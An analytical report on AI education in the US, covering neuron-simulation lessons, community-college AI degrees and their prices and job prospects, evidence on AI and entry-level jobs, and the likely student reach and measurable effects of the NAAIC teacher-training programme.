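In Government Technology's *Neuron Sandbox Gives Students a Glimpse of How GenAI Works*, Touretzky compares teaching AI to teaching electricity, where teachers should give students some explanation instead of telling them that "magic juice" turns on the lights. A simple neuron is outdated as engineering, but Touretzky and colleagues defend it as a useful simplification, like the picture of an atom as a small solar system.

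They are less keen on lessons in which students act out a neural network. They argue that two such activities give a feel for how a network operates but little insight into how the weights and thresholds determine the result. Day of AI's lesson isn't one of the two, but much of the criticism applies to it, because a student can pass a card to the next row without learning why a weight of 0.6 matters.

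The role play needs no arithmetic and shows a whole network at once, but students may not see how a lesson about sandwiches relates to a chatbot. A language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them to make its predictions of the next word more accurate. The neuron exercise shows how weights are adjusted, but not why predicting words should produce an essay or a false quotation. Touretzky accepts that the exercise gives students only part of the answer. A teacher with two lessons to spare could use the role play first to show the network, then the neuron exercise to show what happens inside one node.

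There is little evidence so far that the neuron lessons work. Touretzky and colleagues, who designed Neuron Sandbox, report that "preliminary experiments" with middle school students suggest it can be effective if teachers show students each step of the calculation. They give no sample size or test scores, and were still collecting data when they wrote the article in 2024.

The team has recent experience training teachers. In 2025, 80 teachers from four states completed intensive training for the AI course that began in Georgia, according to Georgia Tech's *Teachers Across Multiple States Prepare to Bring AI Lessons into the Classroom* (2025). Google now supports that work too. But those teachers were preparing to teach in middle schools, often with a whole elective course to fill. High school teachers in AI Under the Hood may not have that much class time. AI Under the Hood doesn't end until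 15 December, so it is too early to know how many of them will use the lessons.

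## The college AI degrees and the jobs after them

All three colleges that lead NAAIC offer associate and bachelor's degrees in AI, and Miami Dade and Maricopa also offer shorter certificates. The degrees prepare students for different kinds of work. Houston mainly teaches students to use models that other people have built, while Maricopa teaches the mathematics and computer science needed to build them. Miami Dade's courses fall between the two.

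### Three colleges, three kinds of degree

The prices below are for local residents and may have risen since they were published. Miami Dade's prices use the 2022–23 rates in the college's *Baccalaureate Proposal Application*, which it sent to the state in 2023. Maricopa's prices are from 2022 and come from Community College Daily's *AI rises across industries and in community colleges*. Houston's price is from about 2023 and comes from Houston City College's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

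| Award | Started | Credits | Who can enter | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Dade certificates | 2023 | 9 or 18 | Students of any subject for the shorter one | About $1,060 or $2,130 |
| Miami Dade associate | Autumn 2023 | 60 | No earlier AI course needed | About $7,090 |
| Miami Dade bachelor's | 2024 | 120 | Students with a suitable associate degree | $14,595, including the first two years |
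| Houston associate | Autumn 2020 | Not given | Students who have taken the state's readiness test | Included below |
| Houston bachelor's | Autumn 2023 | Not given | Holders of Houston's AI associate degree with a 2.5 average, or of another computing associate degree plus nine AI courses | Under $12,000 for both degrees |
| Maricopa certificate | 2020 | 21–36 | People with industry experience or a related degree | $1,785–$3,060 |
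| Maricopa associate | 2020 | 61–76 | No earlier AI course needed | $5,185–$6,460 |
| Maricopa bachelor's | Autumn 2025 | 120 | No programme prerequisites | No dollar figure given |

These prices are low compared with those at public universities. Florida International University, the public university nearest to Miami Dade, would have charged $24,668 for a bachelor's degree at the time. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (BS)* advertises a bachelor's for about 75% less than a public university in Arizona.

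Maricopa's longer certificate is not meant for school leavers. Under the rules in Estrella Mountain Community College's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, students without the required background must take the associate degree instead, and federal financial aid does not cover the certificate. A beginner might consider the three-course certificate in *Foundations of Applied Artificial Intelligence* from Scottsdale Community College, another Maricopa college.

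The colleges disagree most about mathematics. Houston tells applicants they don't need a strong background in it, because professionally built models "already come with the necessary math". Its associate degree trains people to apply such models to business problems. The bachelor's adds courses on robotics, AI in healthcare, AI governance and digital twins, which are computer simulations of real machines or places.

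Maricopa's associate degree includes calculus and linear algebra, according to the 2022 course plan in Chandler-Gilbert Community College's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Its bachelor's degree looks much like a computer science degree. The college's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, Bachelor of Science* lists two calculus courses, discrete mathematics, data structures, deep learning and a two-part final project. The bachelor's programme has no formal prerequisites, but its recommended first term includes calculus, so a student who left school without precalculus would start behind.

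### Miami Dade's associate degree, term by term

A full-time student takes five terms to finish the degree, according to Miami Dade College's *Course Sequence Guide* for students starting in autumn 2024 or later. The third term has a light course load and is probably a summer term, which would make this a two-year degree.

| Term | AI courses | Other courses | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Thinking | Introduction to computers, Python programming, college algebra | 14 |
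| 2 | Machine Learning Foundations; AI and Ethics | English composition, statistics | 12 |
| 3 | – | Databases, a social science | 7 |
| 4 | Natural Language Processing; Computer Vision | Cloud computing, an elective | 14 |
| 5 | AI Application Solutions | An elective, a humanities course, a natural science | 13 |

Students need AI Thinking before machine learning, and machine learning before they can take the courses on language and images. They need both of those courses for AI Application Solutions, which includes projects from local employers, according to The Job's *Practical AI Training*. A student who had already passed AI Thinking through dual enrolment could start machine learning in the first term, though it would be sensible to learn some Python first. The guide only recommends the Python course, so the programming prerequisite that Delgado Fornaguera describes must have been added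 later or apply to a different version of the course.

The six AI courses make up 18 of the 60 credits. Python is the only required programming course, and the required mathematics stops at college algebra and statistics. That is enough to test a model and understand the results, but graduates would need much more programming to become software developers.

The shorter certificate suits people who want to study AI alongside another subject. The college designed it for students with no coding experience and included courses on AI Thinking, ethics and business (Rodriguez, Mederos and Delgado, 2023, *Broadening Participation in Computing and Artificial Intelligence at a Hispanic-Serving Community College*). Students told the project's evaluators that they had learned a lot, but the paper gives no test results or employment figures.

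### Many students, few published graduates

Delgado Fornaguera reports that more than 750 Miami Dade students took AI courses in 2023–24 and that more than 2,000 were taking them by autumn 2025. Santos, who directs the college's emerging technology programmes, also reported "2000+ students enrolled" in a presentation to the county.

Those 2,000 are not all working towards an AI degree, since the count would include an accounting student who takes AI Thinking as an elective. NBC Miami's *Florida's first Bachelor's degree in AI to be offered* reported 600 students in the associate degree before the bachelor's began. The college does not appear to have published a newer figure for either degree, or the number of students who have graduated, found work or earned more. It advertises a ["High Employment Rate"] for the associate degree, but the text underneath describes experts' predictions for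 AI and gives no employment rate.

The college did make forecasts for the bachelor's degree in its application to the state:

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Degrees awarded | 0 | 10 | 27 | 41 |
| Graduates in work | 0 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| Average starting salary | – | $84,020 | $86,540 | $89,136 |

By the application's forecasts, the college should have had 37 graduates by the summer of 2026, 28 of them in work. The college could now compare those forecasts with what happened. The application is inconsistent about the second year, giving eight graduates in work in one place and six in another.

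Houston's associate degree had 45 students in 2020, and the college's AI programmes had more than 320 by early 2024, according to Community Impact (2024). College officials said the average starting salary was $114,000. The first associate class had graduated only in 2023 and the bachelor's degree was six months old, so that average probably came from a small group. The college did not say how many graduates there were or how many already had industry experience. The average is also about $30,000 higher than Miami Dade's forecast for people with a bachelor's degree.

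Houston City College's *Artificial Intelligence* advertises a median wage of $79 an hour and a range of $92,000 to $150,000 a year. But $79 an hour comes to about $164,000 a year for a full-time worker, which is above the top of that range. Both figures seem to be for AI jobs in general, not for the college's graduates.

At Maricopa, 47 students were taking the associate degree in 2022, when the first student had just graduated. 12News later reported 120 students. The number finishing seems to have stayed small, but the graduate counts come from two websites that are not strong sources. Hakia's *Chandler-Gilbert Community College*, a listing on a college comparison site, shows seven AI associate graduates a year. *Artificial Intelligence at Chandler-Gilbert Community College in Chandler, AZ*, a listing on another site, shows four in 2023 but labels them as bachelor's graduates, two years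 before that degree existed.

The number of graduates could be low even if few students failed. Maricopa's part-time plan for the associate degree takes ten terms, so someone who began in 2022 could still be on schedule. Others may never have wanted the degree. Gilreath (2025) describes Christian Vivas, a 37-year-old Miami Dade student who already had a degree in electrical engineering and owned a media studio. He took AI classes to improve his business, and said most of his classmates were also well into their careers.

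Most of Miami Dade's AI students are over 26, so even if the college published high salaries for its graduates, those salaries could mostly reflect what the students knew before they enrolled. An 18-year-old coming straight from high school would need figures for graduates of a similar age with no earlier career.

In December 2025, Houston City College announced $2 million from Google.org for its own expansion into high schools. In the first phase, the college aims to train 40 high school instructors and reach 400 dual enrolment students. In a later phase, it wants more than 3,200 high school students to complete at least one AI course. It has set no target for how many of them should finish a degree or find a job.

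### What an AI technician does

An AI technician helps an organisation use AI without designing new models. Delgado Fornaguera describes the work as preparing data, testing models, automating office tasks and building simple AI agents. Job titles vary a lot, and his examples in Work Shift include data annotators, who label or assess training examples, and supply chain coordinators who work with AI.

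Suppose a clinic wants software to pick out urgent messages from patients. A technician might collect 200 old messages, remove the names, and ask nurses to mark the urgent ones. The technician would then run an existing model on them and compare its answers with the nurses'. If 20 messages were urgent and the model missed four of them and wrongly flagged six others, it would be right 95% of the time. But it would have missed one in five urgent messages, so a good technician would tell the clinic not to rely on it alone.

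This work is useful, and a two-year course could teach it, but clinics may not hire a separate person to do it. A large hospital might give the job to a software engineer, and a small clinic might ask its office manager, who already knows which messages matter.

Delgado Fornaguera argues that technician jobs don't require a computer science degree. He cites Belgica Reyes, who became a data annotator at Handshake, a recruitment software company, after earning Miami Dade's associate degree. Her case shows that the route is possible, but she had already worked in administration, customer service and digital operations, experience that a student straight out of high school would not have. He also points out that the US Department of Labor has made data annotation and prompt engineering eligible for apprenticeships. That gives the jobs official recognition but doesn't show how many there are.

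### Is there a shortage of technicians?

Miami Dade's application for its bachelor's degree contains the most detailed evidence of demand. Using state forecasts, the college counted 1,033 openings a year in its area across five computing occupations. It then subtracted the number of local university graduates with degrees classified as AI, which was zero, and reported an "unmet need" of 1,033.

That is a poor measure of a shortage. Most of the openings were for software developers, and computer science graduates could fill them. The college left those graduates out because their degrees had a different classification code. The same method could show a shortage for any new degree with its own code, even if graduates of existing programs could fill the jobs.

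The forecasts can also be divided by the education each occupation normally requires. Florida and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) disagree on this:

| Occupation | Openings a year | Florida's requirement | BLS requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | 686 | Bachelor's | Bachelor's |
| Data scientists and similar | 10 | Bachelor's | Bachelor's |
| Database administrators and architects | 82 | Associate | Bachelor's |
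| Programmers | 110 | Some training after high school | Bachelor's |
| Other computer occupations | 146 | Some training after high school | Bachelor's |

About a third of the openings were in occupations that Florida classifies as open to people without a bachelor's degree, while the BLS classifies none of the five occupations that way. The college reasonably used the BLS classification to justify its bachelor's degree, but the same argument weakens the case for stopping after two years. None of the five is specifically an AI occupation, so even Florida's figure doesn't measure the number of AI technician jobs.

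The college's count of job postings was much smaller. It found 100 with "artificial intelligence" in the title across three South Florida counties between January 2021 and August 2022, or five a month. It pointed out that many AI jobs have ordinary titles such as "data analyst", so the true number was higher. The search was also done before ChatGPT came out. Neither NAAIC nor its three lead colleges appear to have published a newer count that separates postings asking for an associate degree from those asking for a bachelor's.

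People who run the programmes have acknowledged the problem. Habib Matar, who designed Maricopa's courses, said in 2022 that most organisations required a bachelor's degree to enter the field, and that his college was trying to persuade employers to change. Delgado Fornaguera said in 2024 that larger companies were better able to hire engineers with four-year and advanced degrees, but small firms were keen to work with his students. Those firms may want help with a project more than they want a permanent employee.

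Jyotishi (2026), in *Strengthening Community Colleges for Advanced and Emerging Industries and the American Dream*, told Congress that more than half of the country's 36 million workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics have jobs that don't necessarily need a bachelor's degree. That supports technical education in general, but it can make the AI job market look bigger than it is, because very few of those workers are AI technicians.

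Community colleges certainly had a shortage of AI courses. *Training Tomorrow's AI Workforce*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they awarded virtually no AI-specific degrees in 2020. But the lack of two-year AI graduates is a shortage only if employers would hire them, and current evidence doesn't establish that they would.

### What has happened to entry-level jobs

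The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. The paper groups occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracks employment by age.

After generative AI became widespread, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed ones, controlling for changes that affected everyone at the same company. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not suffer the same fall. Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 dropped by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

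Employment in one group can fall 13% relative to another without the group losing 13% of its jobs. If one group grew from 100 workers to 110 while the other shrank from 100 to 96, the second would have fallen about 13% relative to the first but lost only four jobs.

Other researchers found much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and IT support, and linked their answers to official records. Using chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, looked at how the US mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release and found no clear disruption.

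These results can all be right. A company might have 20 experienced programmers and five juniors. If two juniors leave and the company uses AI instead of replacing them, its junior employment falls by 40% but its total employment falls by only 8%, and the change would be hard to see across the whole economy. A survey of the remaining 23 programmers might find that their pay and hours had not changed. The Danish study mainly measured what happened to people who had jobs, whereas much of the harm to young people would come from jobs that companies never advertised.

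The cause of the American decline is harder to establish. Interest rates rose in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and either could have reduced junior hiring without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology firms, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. Their data end in July 2025, and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since.

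The payroll study raises particular doubts about Miami Dade's forecast. Software developers and testers made up two-thirds of the openings the college counted, and the state expected their numbers to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2029. The college retrieved that forecast in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The study raises similar doubts for Houston, which describes the entry-level roles for its associate graduates as "remarkably similar" to software development.

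Workers without a bachelor's degree face risks outside computing too. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 15 million of them in jobs highly exposed to AI, which means that AI could affect much of the work, not that the jobs have gone. Nearly 11 million of these workers are in "gateway" jobs, which have usually helped people gain skills and move to better-paid work. Almost half of the routes from gateway jobs to higher-paid ones are also highly exposed.

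### Should schools train AI technicians?

The case for teaching AI early also applies to students who won't become technicians. In a February 2026 opinion article for The Hechinger Report, Delgado Fornaguera predicted that people will stop talking about "AI jobs", just as they don't talk about "internet jobs", because every profession will use AI. An Intel executive quoted by The Job similarly said that only about 2% of American workers are in typical IT roles, but AI is useful in human resources, manufacturing and even a flower shop. If they are right, a teacher who reaches a class of future nurses and electricians may do more good than one who recruits two students for an AI degree.

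But this is a better argument for adding AI to other subjects than for a separate AI degree. A nurse who can test the message-sorting software also knows which messages are urgent, while an AI technician would have to ask. Miami Dade's nine-credit certificate fits this view because a student can combine it with a degree in another subject.

The opposing view is that AI now does much of the routine coding and data work that beginners used to start with. If so, a course built around running ready-made models could prepare students for tasks that the next model will do by itself. Houston's associate degree seems the most at risk, because the college promotes it partly by saying that students can leave the mathematics and deeper programming to others. Data annotation work could also shrink if models do more of the labelling.

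NAAIC can fairly reply that, as Miami Dade's Eduardo Salcedo says, the tools keep changing but the habits of testing, documentation, privacy and judgement remain. Someone has to take responsibility when software misses an urgent message, and organisations that use more AI will have more of it to check. However, this may not mean more jobs for 20-year-olds, because AI may also let one experienced person do checks that once took five, and employers may prefer to give that responsibility to someone who already knows the business.

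A student who starts ninth grade in 2026 will normally finish high school in 2030, an associate degree in 2032 and a bachelor's in 2034. No forecast of AI jobs is reliable that far ahead. The student also can't infer a likely salary from the colleges' advertising or assume that an associate degree in AI will be enough to get a job in the field.

The courses are cheap by American standards, the certificates count towards the degrees, and a bachelor's degree qualifies graduates for far more computing jobs than an associate degree does. A student who takes algebra in ninth grade and continues to precalculus by 2030 could start any of the three colleges' programmes, including Maricopa's, or study something else. Before choosing a programme, a student would benefit from asking the college how many recent school leavers finished the degree and what jobs they got.

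## How the courses compare and whether teacher training reaches students

Six organisations train high school teachers for NAAIC, and the programmes with published hours range from about eight hours to 50. The table combines the dates and formats in MeriTalk SLG's list with the providers' published details about their courses.

| Provider | Hours | Format | Main aim | Credential | Lessons for students | Help in the school year | Published results |
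|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompTIA | 8–11 (spring), 50 (summer) | Self-paced; live welcome in spring | Using AI | CompCert | A student course, for sale | None announced | None known |
| Knowledge Pillars | Not given; under five weeks | Self-paced, live welcome | AI in business, coding | Three certifications | "Classroom ready resources", not described | Help with classroom use, no dates | None known |
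| Day of AI | Probably 8 | Live | How AI works, judging it | None listed | Free units lasting several hours | None announced | Teachers' ratings and confidence |
| aiEDU | Five evenings | Live | Judging AI | None listed | Ten-minute warm-ups | Second group began in late September | Counts of people reached |
| AI4K12 | Not given; 13 weeks | Not given | How AI works | None listed | Hands-on projects, not described | Course runs all autumn | Early trials of neuron lessons, no scores |
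| Intel | Not given | Not given | General AI literacy | None listed | More than 100 lesson plans | None announced | None known |

All the courses are free, and teachers who take any of them can join the consortium's community of practice. No provider appears to have published a test of what high school students learned from the teachers it trained.

Most courses that offer a credential don't supply free lessons. According to NSF's abstract, teachers should earn a credential and then bring new AI content into class, so most would need at least two courses. Knowledge Pillars comes closest to offering both a credential and lessons, but teachers can't tell in advance how much classroom material they will get.

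Because AI4K12's course meets during the school year, a teacher whose lesson goes badly in October can raise it at the next session, while teachers who took the summer courses may have only the community of practice to turn to.

### From 600 teachers to 12,600 students

NAAIC wants more students to start AI degrees, but it trains only their teachers. Some people drop out at every step between that training and an additional AI student. A teacher has to finish a course and then teach some of it. A student has to learn something from the lessons and then choose an AI degree that they would not have chosen anyway.

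Suppose that 600 teachers start, 70% finish, half of those teach a unit on AI, and each reaches 60 students. That makes 420 finishers, 210 of them teaching AI, and 12,600 students. These rates are only illustrative, and the total moves a lot when they change:

| Assumption | Teachers who finish | Teachers who teach a unit | Students each | Students reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 420 | 210 | 60 | 12,600 |
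| Only half finish | 300 | 150 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Only a quarter of finishers teach AI | 420 | 105 | 60 | 6,300 |
| Each reaches one class of 25 | 420 | 210 | 25 | 5,250 |
| All three lower rates together | 300 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| Each reaches 200, as NSF assumes for CSTA | 420 | 210 | 200 | 42,000 |

Halving any one rate halves the total, but some rates can rise more than others. If every teacher finished the training, the total in the starting example would rise to 18,000 students. If instead every finisher taught a unit, it would double to 25,200. On these assumptions, the consortium would reach more students by helping teachers use the training than by keeping them from dropping out.

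The total also includes students who would have had AI lessons anyway. If a third of the 210 teachers had already planned to teach AI, the training would have added 140 teachers and 8,400 students.

NAAIC hopes for "thousands" of future AI students. If that means at least 2,000, about one in six of the 12,600 students would have to choose an AI pathway because of the lessons. That seems a lot to expect from a single unit, and far too much from a ten-minute warm-up.

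### How many trained teachers use what they learned

A few small studies from 2025 and 2026 give real rates to compare with these. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) describes a pilot in Washington state in which 21 teachers learned to set up AI conversations for their classes. Two never completed the technical set-up, and three decided the activities didn't fit their curriculum that term. The other 16 reached 878 students, or about 55 each, which is close to the 60 in the example. But the researchers paid these teachers by the hour, and using an AI tool in class takes less preparation than teaching how AI works.

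Completion was lower in a programme that ran from October to May. *AI Scholars Program*, by Tian, Rajapaksha and colleagues, describes the programme, which had 12 school teachers and 51 college students. To earn $1,000, participants had to attend six webinars and run an AI project for schools. Eight of the teachers finished, but only 22 of the college students did. Nine teams taught between 232 and 282 students in all, or about one class per team.

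Short workshops seem to lead to less teaching of AI. *Engaging High School Teachers with Artificial Intelligence Concepts, Applications, and Developments* (Jaksic, Ansaf and Massey, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Colorado for nine high school teachers, scheduled from 9 a.m. to noon. Everyone who answered the exit survey was positive, but the researchers report only one teacher who then added AI content to a course, and that course was already about coding and AI. Others may have used the material without telling the researchers.

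If one in nine of the 420 finishers in the example went on to teach, as in Colorado, they would reach 2,800 students. If 16 out of 19 did, as among the Washington teachers who completed the set-up, they would reach about 21,000. The share who go on to teach is therefore the biggest unknown in the estimate, and none of NAAIC's partners has published it for the consortium's courses.

The most detailed record of what educators do after AI training comes from colleges. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 87 college educators who built chatbots during an online course. The researchers could read the instructions each educator wrote and every conversation people later had with the chatbots, more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half. Of the 214 chatbots the educators built, only 36 (17%) reached their intended students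 or staff, though sharing was optional.

The educators mostly used the parts of the course that came with a template. The template had slots for the chatbot's role and for background about its users, and each appeared in nearly 90% of the chatbots' instructions. The course also taught educators to give a chatbot worked examples to imitate, but the template had no slot for them, and only 31% of the instructions included any. Similarly, a high school teacher may be much more likely to use a finished lesson than an idea from a webinar.

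Templates can also go unedited. Twenty-seven of the chatbots still had the template's original text. Xiao and colleagues also found that builders seldom tested their chatbots against misuse and had not tested for 74% of the kinds that later occurred. A teacher with a ready-made AI lesson could make a similar mistake by running it as written without checking whether the class understood it.

### What randomised trials found

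Researchers have not yet run a large trial of AI training for high school teachers, so the best evidence comes from other subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence Linking Mathematics and Science Professional Development* (Lynch, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) combined 46 randomised trials, all but one of them American. The average programme lasted 57 hours.

Training raised teachers' knowledge by 0.54 standard deviations and the quality of their teaching by 0.49. Either gain would move an average teacher up about 20 places in a ranking of 100.

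Students' achievement was also 0.24 standard deviations higher for each extra standard deviation by which a programme improved teaching. For teachers' knowledge, the figure was 0.08, too small to rule out chance. Teachers can therefore learn a great deal from a programme without their students benefiting much. These are comparisons between programmes, so they don't prove that better teaching caused the gains. Lynch and colleagues also found signs that some studies with disappointing results had never been published.

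They also summarise their own 2019 review, which covered both training and new curriculum materials. Students gained 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical student from 50th to about 42nd in a class of 100. Programmes that combined training with new materials raised results by about 0.10 standard deviations more than programmes with only one of the two. Gains were also larger in programmes that held meetings where teachers could discuss problems with the new lessons. The number of training hours made no clear difference.

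This is encouraging for Day of AI, whose training is built around its lessons, and for the community of practice, if teachers use it to solve classroom problems. It is less encouraging for CompTIA's course, which is long but comes with no free lessons for students. The review also found that training with an online component produced gains about 0.15 smaller than training without one, which is a concern for the whole programme. But the studies it covered date from before 2017, when teachers had much less experience of video classes.

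Some expensive teacher training has had disappointing results, which averages obscure. Michael Garet and colleagues ran three large randomised trials for the US Department of Education. *Teacher Training in Reading Found to Have Mixed Effect* (Manzo, 2008) reports on one for teachers of seven- and eight-year-olds. The department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, summarises the two mathematics trials in *Middle School Mathematics Professional Development Impact Study* and *Elementary School Math Professional Development Impact Evaluation*.

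| Trial | Training | Teachers' knowledge | Teaching | Students' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, second grade, 90 schools | Eight days, with or without a coach | Rose | More explicit instruction | Little effect |
| Mathematics, seventh grade, 88 schools | 68 hours in the first year | No detectable change | Better at drawing out students' thinking, no change on two other measures | No detectable gain |
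| Mathematics, fourth grade, 73 schools | 93 hours in one year | Up 21 percentile points | Explanations up 23 percentile points | Down 2 percentile points |

The fourth-grade trial is the hardest to dismiss. What Works Clearinghouse's *Focusing on Mathematical Knowledge* (2026), a federal review, gives the trial's design its top rating. The teachers, who were volunteers, spent 80 hours on mathematics in the summer, met five times to discuss students' work, and received feedback on three filmed lessons. They knew more mathematics and explained it better, yet their students did no better than other students. The small drop in scores was mostly within the range of chance, although the review marks the difference on state tests as statistically significant.

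Follow-up doesn't make a weak course effective either. In China, Loyalka and Popova (2017) randomly assigned teachers to training alone, training with follow-up, training with a check on what they had learned, or no training. None of the training improved teachers' or students' results. Teachers found the content too theoretical and the sessions too passive.

There is good reason to be more hopeful about training teachers in AI than in mathematics. In the mathematics trials, students of untrained teachers still had mathematics lessons all year, so the training had to improve on a full course. Many students of an untrained teacher will have no lessons on neural networks at all, so even a fairly good unit could teach them far more than they would otherwise learn. Teachers' knowledge may also matter more in AI, because a fourth-grade teacher already knows some fractions, but a business teacher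 may be unable to begin a lesson on machine learning without training.

But this argument works only if the training leads to lessons that would not have happened otherwise. It is also weaker for lessons on using chatbots, because many students already use them without a teacher's help.

### Similar programmes

Of the large programmes, CSTA's training weeks are the most similar to NAAIC's. CSTA's *AI PD Weeks* puts the training at 35 to 50 hours, including support during the school year, and counts 1,171 participants in six states in the summer of 2026, 418 of them in Indiana. *New $11M Effort Aims to Train Teachers in AI* (Langreo, 2026) reports that CSTA's grant also pays teachers to attend 12 to 16 hours of sessions after the summer. The pay is a big advantage over NAAIC, which has announced none.

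In CSTA's first self-reported results, 92% of participants felt prepared to teach about AI, and their confidence in teaching it rose by 49%. Bryan Twarek, who leads CSTA's research, told Langreo that there is little research on how teachers make AI a lasting part of their lessons. CSTA plans to use part of the grant to study this. Its findings could help NAAIC, though CSTA's teachers get more support than NAAIC's.

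A similar NSF EAGER award of $299,709, with aiEDU as one of the partners, funds a data science and AI training week for "master teachers" who will serve as national experts. Training a small group this way could be a better use of a small grant, because 30 well-trained teachers who each trained 20 colleagues would also reach 600 teachers. But the colleagues would get their training second-hand, and the plan would fail if the 30 had no time to train them. The project ends in June 2027, so NAAIC may be able to learn from it before its own grant ends.

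Northeastern University's programme is much smaller. Its first group of 12 Massachusetts educators studied online modules, attended an intensive week in July 2025 and then had monthly sessions for a year (Northeastern University, *New Northeastern initiative prepares STEM educators for effective AI integration*). The project's leader reports the early results in Zeid (2026), *Engineering Tomorrow's AI-Powered STEM Teachers*. Teachers who had been sceptical said they were now using AI in their classes and felt much more confident. Some planned to train colleagues or advise their districts. The programme mainly trains teachers to use AI in science and engineering lessons, so their students may learn little about how AI works.

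NAAIC's grant is too small to pay teachers as much as the University of Virginia, which offered $40 an hour for its 14-week course, or $1,680 for 42 hours.

NAAIC is one of many organizations offering teachers AI training. Colleague AI's *Call for NSF-funded AI Training Participants* advertises free training with the University of Washington for at least 4,800 educators, eight times NAAIC's target. In an Education Week survey that Langreo cites, 58% of US teachers had attended at least one training session on using AI in their work by March 2026, up from 29% in early 2024.

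One session on writing emails with a chatbot would count towards that 58%, so the figure doesn't show that most teachers can teach AI. But it suggests that beginners' courses on using AI are becoming easier to find outside NAAIC, so NAAIC would add more by steering teachers towards courses on how AI works, which fewer of them are likely to have taken.

### What NAAIC could afford to measure

IES budgeted $8.2 million for the fourth-grade mathematics trial and $21.2 million for the seventh-grade one. Even the smaller budget is 27 times NAAIC's grant, so NAAIC can't afford a similar trial, but it could learn a lot for about $30,000, a tenth of its grant.

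Asking teachers how confident they feel would not show what they know, though it would be the cheapest option. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 288 current and future teachers in Taiwan rated their own AI skills on 15 statements and answered 25 multiple-choice questions. One question asked which classroom task suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Teachers' self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores, with some overestimating their skills and others underestimating them. NAAIC could give its teachers a short test of this kind before and after each course at almost no cost.

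NAAIC would then need to know which teachers had taught AI, what they taught and for how long. An email survey of all 600 teachers could easily mislead. If 150 replied and 120 of them had taught a unit, NAAIC could report a rate of 80%, but the true rate would be 20% if none of the other teachers had. It would be better to choose 200 teachers at random and pay each of them $40 to reply and, if they had taught AI, to send the lesson plan, at a total cost of $8,000. If nearly all of them answered, the result should be within about six percentage points of the true rate.

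Some teachers can provide even better evidence, because aiEDU already asks those in its separate paid fellowship to run and film two or three classroom activities. A few films would show whether students were working out how a neuron behaves or just watching a slide about it.

To find out what the training had added, NAAIC would need a comparison group. It could invite 120 teachers to apply for training in the summer of 2027 and ask half of them, chosen at random, to wait until the winter. Suppose that 30 of the 60 trained teachers had taught a unit by December, and so had 18 of the 60 who were waiting. The training would then account for 12 of the 30, a difference just large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

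The same 120 teachers could each give one class a 15-minute quiz on AI, whether or not they had taught the subject. At $100 a teacher, this would cost $12,000 and leave $10,000 for running the study. If about a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between classes, the study could reliably detect an average difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It might miss a gain as small as the 0.21 standard deviations in Lynch and colleagues' earlier review, but students' first lessons in AI should have a larger effect on a quiz about AI.

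The plan has practical problems. Districts would have to agree to it. Some waiting teachers would train elsewhere, which would make NAAIC's courses look less effective than they are. The results would also arrive only weeks before the grant's probable end in January 2028.

Students' choice of degree would take longer to measure, because a student in tenth grade in autumn 2027 will normally finish high school in 2030. But if NAAIC recorded which teachers had won the draw, Miami Dade could check in 2030 whether more students from the trained teachers' local schools had enrolled in its AI courses. With so few local teachers in the draw, only a very large difference would be convincing.
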